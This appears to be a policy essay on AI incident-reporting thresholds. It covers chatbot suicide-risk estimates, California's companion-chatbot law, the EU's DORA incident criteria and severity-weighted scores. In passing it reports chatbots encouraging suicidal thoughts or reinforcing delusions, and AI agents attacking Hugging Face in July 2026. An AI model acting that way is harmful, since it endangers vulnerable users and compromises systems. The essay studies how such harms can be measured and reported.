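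A rise in AI incidents can mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that more people report problems. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these by estimating both harm and exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. They tested this on conversations in which American users sought a chatbot's help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

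| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of harmful conversations still rose by about two thirds because use tripled. A trigger based on the count would have registered a worsening problem, and one based on the rate an improvement. A regulator needs both measures, the rate to judge whether safeguards are working and the count to judge how many people are still at risk.

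The absolute figures are weak. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every chatbot and to both years, so their exposure estimate can grow only if the number of users grows. They took the harmful shares from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, which OpenAI says do not represent average use. The direction of change is more believable than the totals, but they gave only a 59% probability to exposure rising and harm per conversation falling.

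Mengesha and colleagues' search of incident databases shows why raw counts are worse. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, with one victim each, and twelve for 2025, which together implied between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on suicidal users, accounted for almost all of the increase in cases. In the OECD's database, matching entries rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

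### Duties to publish counts

California's Senate Bill 243, enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report counts without any harm threshold. It defines companion chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

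The law avoids the attribution problem because an operator can count its referrals without deciding whether its chatbot harmed anyone. But as with carmakers' crash reports, an operator that detects more cases will appear to have a bigger problem. The required report also omits the number of users, so readers cannot calculate a rate. The counts would be far more informative if the report included that number and an outside estimate of how many cases the operator misses.

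Similar duties could cover images. X has begun to send Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, quarterly reports on how it handles complaints about suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026). A report on altered photos could give the number of complaints and the time X took to remove each image. Removal time matters because an image can keep doing harm while it stays online. Of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample, 29% were still accessible on X on 15 January.

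### Privacy, baselines and the cost of measuring

To estimate how many users show signs of suicidal planning, a company has to analyse private conversations, most of which have nothing to do with suicide. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns, and that researchers can sometimes identify people in anonymised data. A law can require companies to publish only totals, as California's does, but the company still has to analyse the conversations. Linking conversations to medical or death records would give better evidence of harm but intrude much further on privacy. Relying on complaints is less intrusive because users choose what to send, but it misses everyone who does not complain.

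Another objection is that companies would set their own baselines. Gomez and colleagues expect this to happen if tolerances come before common categories. With a 10% tolerance, a company that starts with 0.14% of users in distress could reach 0.154% without reporting, while one that starts at 0.07% would have to report at 0.077%. Companies would then benefit from starting with a high rate. Pooling data across developers would give a common baseline, but companies with many teenage users would object that their rates are naturally higher, and the regulator would have to adjust for age.

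Companies can also end up worse off for measuring harm. OpenAI's estimates led to headlines about a mental health crisis and an entry in the AI Incident Database, while Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini and so had none to explain. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it not to measure harm. Requiring all large operators to measure the same things would remove most of that disadvantage. Gailmard and colleagues also recommend legal protection for those who report, as in aviation and vaccine safety. For chatbots, the protection would have to be narrow. A law could stop courts from treating a published distress rate as proof of fault but still let a bereaved family use the transcript of a particular conversation as evidence.

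## Severity-weighted triggers: EU finance rules and a worked AI example

A threshold that counts only deaths and serious injuries leaves out Grok's fake nudes and most of the distress that chatbots may cause, no matter how many people are affected. A law could instead let several kinds of harm count towards one trigger. Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU already follow a rule of this kind, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025.

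DORA covers failures of computer systems. It defines an incident as a single event "or a series of linked events" that is unplanned and harms the firm's data or services. That wording avoids much of the dispute over what California means by a "single incident". Firms must report only "major" incidents, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out how to identify them.

### How DORA combines different harms

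The incident must first affect a critical service, such as one the firm needs a licence to provide. It must then normally meet at least two of six thresholds.

| Criterion | Any one of these meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; more than 30% of the financial firms it deals with; more than 10% of a normal day's transactions, by number or value; any client or firm of special importance |
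| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; a likely loss of clients that matters to the business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours in total, or more than two hours of downtime in a system that supports a critical function |
| Countries | An impact in two or more member states |
| Data | Loss, corruption or exposure of data that damages the firm's business objectives or its compliance |
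| Cost | More than €100,000, before any insurance payout or other recovery |

Each row counts only once, so an outage that affects 15% of a bank's clients and 15% of its transactions meets only one threshold. A malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss is a major incident without meeting a second threshold, even if no client notices and the firm loses no money.

The client threshold combines a percentage with a fixed number because either would work badly alone. A bank with 20 million clients could lock out two million of them without meeting the 10% test, and a bank with 50,000 clients could never meet the 100,000 test.

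DORA's test is a checklist rather than a weighted sum, so it ignores how far an incident is above or below each threshold. An outage that locks out 99,000 of a bank's two million clients for 119 minutes and costs €99,000 meets none of the thresholds for clients, downtime or cost. Under the client threshold, locking out ten million clients counts the same as locking out 100,001.

### One outage, twice

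Suppose a faulty software update locks 90,000 of a bank's two million customers out of its mobile app for three hours on a Sunday.

| Criterion | What happened | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | 90,000 clients (4.5%) and 4% of a normal day's transactions | No |
| Reputation | No press coverage or pattern of complaints so far | Not yet |
| Duration | Three hours of downtime | Yes |
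| Countries | One | No |
| Data | Accounts out of reach for three hours, with no wider effect on the business | No |
| Cost | €60,000 | No |

The app is a critical service, but the outage meets only one threshold, so the bank doesn't have to report it. The bank would have to report it if a newspaper ran a story on Monday or if it received repeated complaints from different customers, which are quite likely when 90,000 people can't reach their money.

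Even if nobody complains, a grouping rule may apply. Firms must treat recurring minor incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test. Suppose the same fault returns four months later and locks out 50,000 other customers for 90 minutes, at a cost of €45,000. This second outage meets no threshold by itself, but the two outages together affected 140,000 clients and cost €105,000, so the bank now has a major incident. It should discover this in its mandatory monthly check for recurring incidents.

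The rule still allows some splitting. If the second outage came seven months after the first, the bank would have nothing to report. The bank also decides whether two failures share a cause, which depends on how broadly it describes the cause. "Faulty update to the login system" would cover few incidents, while "poor change management" might cover half of its IT failures. The rule also exempts the smallest firms.

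A firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the fuller one.

### The first year of reports

The EU's three financial supervisors, the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), counted 3,383 major incidents for 2025 in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). That is an average of 0.18 per firm a year, or one report every five or six years, although banks and other credit institutions averaged 0.57. The total excludes about 15% of the incidents that firms had notified, because the final reports had not arrived by February 2026.

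Most incidents did little visible damage. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, and about 1% affected more than a million transactions. The cost was listed as below €1,000 in half of the reports and left blank in another 15%. Downtime and the number of clients or transactions affected were the most common grounds for reporting.

The ESAs suggest that firms contained most incidents quickly, while banks conclude from the same figures that the thresholds are too low. The published data don't show who is right, partly because they give the number of affected clients and not the share. An outage that affects 600 people is trivial for a large bank but may lock out every client of a small investment firm, which the 10% test should catch. The cost figures are also doubtful. The ESAs suspect that some firms left out staff time, and some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered.

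Grouping works only within a firm, so one failure can still produce many reports. On 27 February 2025, a storage fault stopped T2, the central banks' system for large payments, for about ten hours. Every firm for which this was a major incident had to report it separately, and the monthly total jumped. FESE (2025), which represents European stock exchanges, wants groups of exchanges and similar firms to be allowed to file combined reports. That would save work, but supervisors would still need each firm's figures to tell how far a failure had spread.

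### Complaints about volume

AFME, a lobby group for banks, predicted "significant overreporting" while the thresholds were still in draft, and singled out the rule on recurring incidents. The supervisors made some concessions by making harm to a critical service a necessary condition and adjusting the client thresholds to reduce the burden, according to a summary of the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Final report on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2024).

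Banks were still unhappy after six months of reporting. AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025) complained that some national authorities had told banks that incidents they had reported under the rules were not major. It also called for abolishing the recurring-incident rule, arguing that broad cause labels grouped unrelated failures together. A year later, AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026) described the test as "only loosely aligned with actual impact". AFME wants to remove downtime and cost from the criteria and raise the country threshold from two to three. Its members often meet the two-country threshold through cross-border payment systems even when clients in both countries notice little or nothing.

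The complaint about the country threshold is convincing, because for an international bank it reflects the firm's structure more than the harm. The case against the downtime criterion is weaker, because downtime is the easiest criterion to measure within hours, and without it many outages would become reportable only once the firm had counted the affected clients. AFME is right that an average of 0.18 hides the burden on large banks and the work of checking incidents that turn out not to qualify, but it misquotes the figure as monthly. If 3,383 reports a year were spread evenly over the 27 member states, each state would have about ten a month.

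The thresholds did not change in 2026. The main dispute that year was over where firms should send their reports. The Commission had proposed a single EU portal for reporting incidents under several laws, in a separate package from the one that amended the AI Act. In an opinion on the proposal, the European Central Bank (2026) asked legislators to leave DORA out. It argued that a DORA report can set off crisis procedures within hours and that an extra system could delay them. Firms would also still have to fill in a different form for each law.

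Member states announced their position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would replace the single portal with an entry point in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). They will negotiate once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. AFME expects a wider review of DORA in 2027, which could reopen the thresholds.

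### Putting different harms on one scale

DORA sets a separate threshold for each criterion, so applying it doesn't require weighing locked-out clients against lost euros. A rule that adds different kinds of harm together needs a severity weight for each. Other fields have produced such weights in at least three ways.

Logarithmic scales sort events into levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident. Assessors rate an event separately for its effects on people and the environment, on radiation barriers inside the plant, and on the safety systems that should prevent an accident. The highest rating becomes the event's level, so moderate harm in three areas counts no more than moderate harm in one. Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness when they rated AI incidents.

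Levels also can't be added directly. If level 3 stands for 1,000 units of harm, two level-3 events make 2,000 units, which is level 3.3, not level 6. Europe's aviation risk scores avoid this problem by converting each score back into a number before adding. The top level of the nuclear event scale has no upper limit, so Chernobyl and Fukushima are both at level 7, although Chernobyl released far more radioactive material.

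Health economists use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which measure years of healthy life lost:

DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its disability weight).

A disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who dies at 40 and would otherwise have lived to 85 accounts for 45 DALYs. The Global Burden of Disease study gives moderate depression a weight of about 0.4, so six months of it accounts for 0.2 DALYs. On these figures, that death equals 225 such episodes.

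The weights come mostly from surveys in which people judge which of two patients is healthier. The method gives a year of healthy life the same value for everyone, so the death of an 80-year-old with nine years left counts a fifth as much as the death at 40. It also counts only losses of health, so a biased system that rejects someone for a job adds no DALYs unless the rejection makes them ill.

Regulators who compare costs and benefits put money values on injuries. They usually start from how much money people trade for small changes in risk. If workers give up $1,370 a year in wages to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 workers together give up $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation has used that figure for 2024. It values a serious injury at 10.5% of a death, a moderate one at 4.7% and a minor one at 0.3%.

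With money as the unit, property damage can go into the same total. But the method assumes that workers know the risks they take and could refuse them. It also produces lower values where people are poorer, unless the regulator applies one value to everyone, as the department does.

### A simple AI score

Suppose a law requires AI companies to report an incident when its score is above 50, with

score = (10 × deaths) + (1 × serious injuries) + (0.05 × moderate harms).

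A moderate harm here is one that disrupts someone's life for weeks or months but leaves no lasting damage, such as a period of severe anxiety. The weights are illustrative. The table compares the score with a rule like the fifty-person threshold in American frontier AI laws.

| Incident | Score | Report under the score? | Report if more than fifty are dead or seriously injured? |
|---|---|---|---|
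| 49 deaths | 490 | Yes | No |
| 51 serious injuries | 51 | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 moderate harms | 250 | Yes | No |

The score corrects an odd result of the fifty-person line, under which 51 broken arms require a report but 49 deaths do not. Six deaths, 51 serious injuries or 1,001 moderate harms would each bring the score above 50, and harms of different severity are added together. An incident with two deaths, 20 serious injuries and 300 moderate harms scores 55, although only 22 people would count towards the fifty-person line.

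If we cut the weight of a moderate harm from 0.05 to 0.005, the first two incidents keep their scores, but the third falls from 250 to 25, and the company no longer has to tell anyone about the harm to 5,000 people. The reporting requirement changes at a weight of 0.01. Whether the company must report this incident to the public authorities therefore depends on whether a serious injury is as bad as 20 moderate harms, 100 or 200, and reasonable people could easily disagree about that.

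The established measures help a little, but the definition of moderate harm can matter as much as its weight. With a death fixed at 10, the transport department's values give a serious injury a weight of 1.05, almost the same as in the score, and a moderate injury 0.47. The DALY figures give six months of moderate depression a weight of 0.04. Both of these weights for moderate harm are above 0.01, so both would support a report. But two weeks of mild depression, with a disability weight of about 0.15, would get only 0.001, and 5,000 cases would score about 6.

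### Grouping and vulnerable victims

Like a headcount, the score needs a grouping rule, because it depends on what counts as one incident. The faulty dosing advice at forty hospitals scores 120 as one incident, but only 3 per hospital if each is counted separately. A rule modelled on DORA's would add up all harm from the same apparent root cause within six months, with a monthly check. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of root cause for AI (technical, capability and contextual) and would give them different time windows.

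A six-month counting period would be too short for some slow harms. The hiring system that took three points off one group's scores deprived 1,237 people of an interview in a year. If the law treated each lost interview as a moderate harm, the year's total would be 62, enough to require a report. Any six-month period would include only about half of that, or 31, so the fault could continue indefinitely without becoming reportable.

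The same harm can also be worse for some victims than for others. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that reinforces delusional thinking in someone who already has psychosis. They point out that AI developers already predict users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but do not use this information to rate the severity of incidents.

A multiplier would be a simple way to include it. Suppose moderate harms have the lower weight of 0.005, and harm to a child counts three times. If 4,000 of the 5,000 victims are children, the score is

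0.005 × (3 × 4,000 + 1,000) = 65,

and the company has to report. With a multiplier of two it would be 45, and no report would be due. It would be wise to limit the multiplier to non-fatal harm. There is a good argument that the same abuse injures a child more than an adult, but the law shouldn't have to rank deaths. A company would also need to know or estimate who the victims were, which means handling data about age and health that it might otherwise not collect.

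### The case against weights, and some replies

Any set of weights contains value judgements that a formula can hide. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own severity scale, which treats death, distress, loss of dignity and political manipulation as comparable. They also warn that thresholds favour harms that are easy to count, such as casualties and property damage, over harms that are diffuse or fall mostly on marginalised groups.

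A plain headcount also assigns weights. The fifty-person line counts each death or serious injury as 1 and every other injury as 0. California pairs fifty people with $1 billion in damage, which implies about $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. The transport department would value fifty deaths at $685 million and fifty serious injuries at $72 million. Publishing a table of weights at least lets people see what they disagree about, but it doesn't settle who should decide. For harms like election manipulation, a separate trigger may be better than an invented weight.

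The scores also look more exact than they are. A company might know only that between 800 and 5,000 users suffered moderate harm, which puts its score anywhere from 40 to 250. Companies also have an incentive to mislabel injuries. A company with 51 serious injuries can lower its score from 51 to 49.1 by reclassifying two of them as moderate.

Tiers reduce the effect of such errors. An incident that scores from 5 to 50 could go into a quarterly summary, one above 50 could require a report within 15 days, and one above 100 could require a report within 72 hours. The company with 49.1 points would still have to disclose the injuries, but later and in less detail. The yearly log for small health data breaches works similarly. Tiers add thresholds that companies may try to stay under, but crossing each one has smaller consequences.

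Lobbying is a harder problem, because a small change to a weight can remove thousands of people from the count. Few people would notice a weight in an annex moving from 0.05 to 0.005, whereas anyone could see the change when lawmakers lowered California's threshold from 100 people to 50. The experience with DORA suggests that companies would press for such changes, since two of the criteria that AFME most wants to remove or narrow, downtime and countries, are among those that trigger the most reports. Plain numeric thresholds attract lobbying too, as the campaign to raise the American threshold for cash reports shows. A legislature could put the weights in the law itself, or require the regulator to publish a list of the past incidents that any new weight would have excluded when it introduces that weight.

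Companies may also struggle to calculate a score before the deadline. Banks make this complaint about DORA's cost criterion, which requires them to add up overtime, legal advice, lost revenue and other such items while they are still repairing the system. For AI incidents, finding out what happened to the victims would take the most time.

DORA allows rough first reports. Firms may estimate costs, and may estimate the number of clients from comparable periods. The first notification contains only limited information, and a firm can later reclassify the incident as not major. An AI law could similarly require a report once the score is likely to exceed 50 and let the company correct it afterwards. It would need fixed deadlines for those corrections, or first guesses would stay on file, as placeholder figures have for health data breaches.

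Some events are so dangerous that they should be reported before anyone has estimated even a rough score. The theft of a powerful model's weights, for example, scores 0 on the day it happens. For these events, a law can keep triggers that make a single occurrence reportable, as DORA does for malicious intrusions. If the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a European bank in the same way, the bank would probably have had to notify its supervisor within a day, regardless of the cost or the number of clients affected, but DORA would not have required anything of OpenAI.
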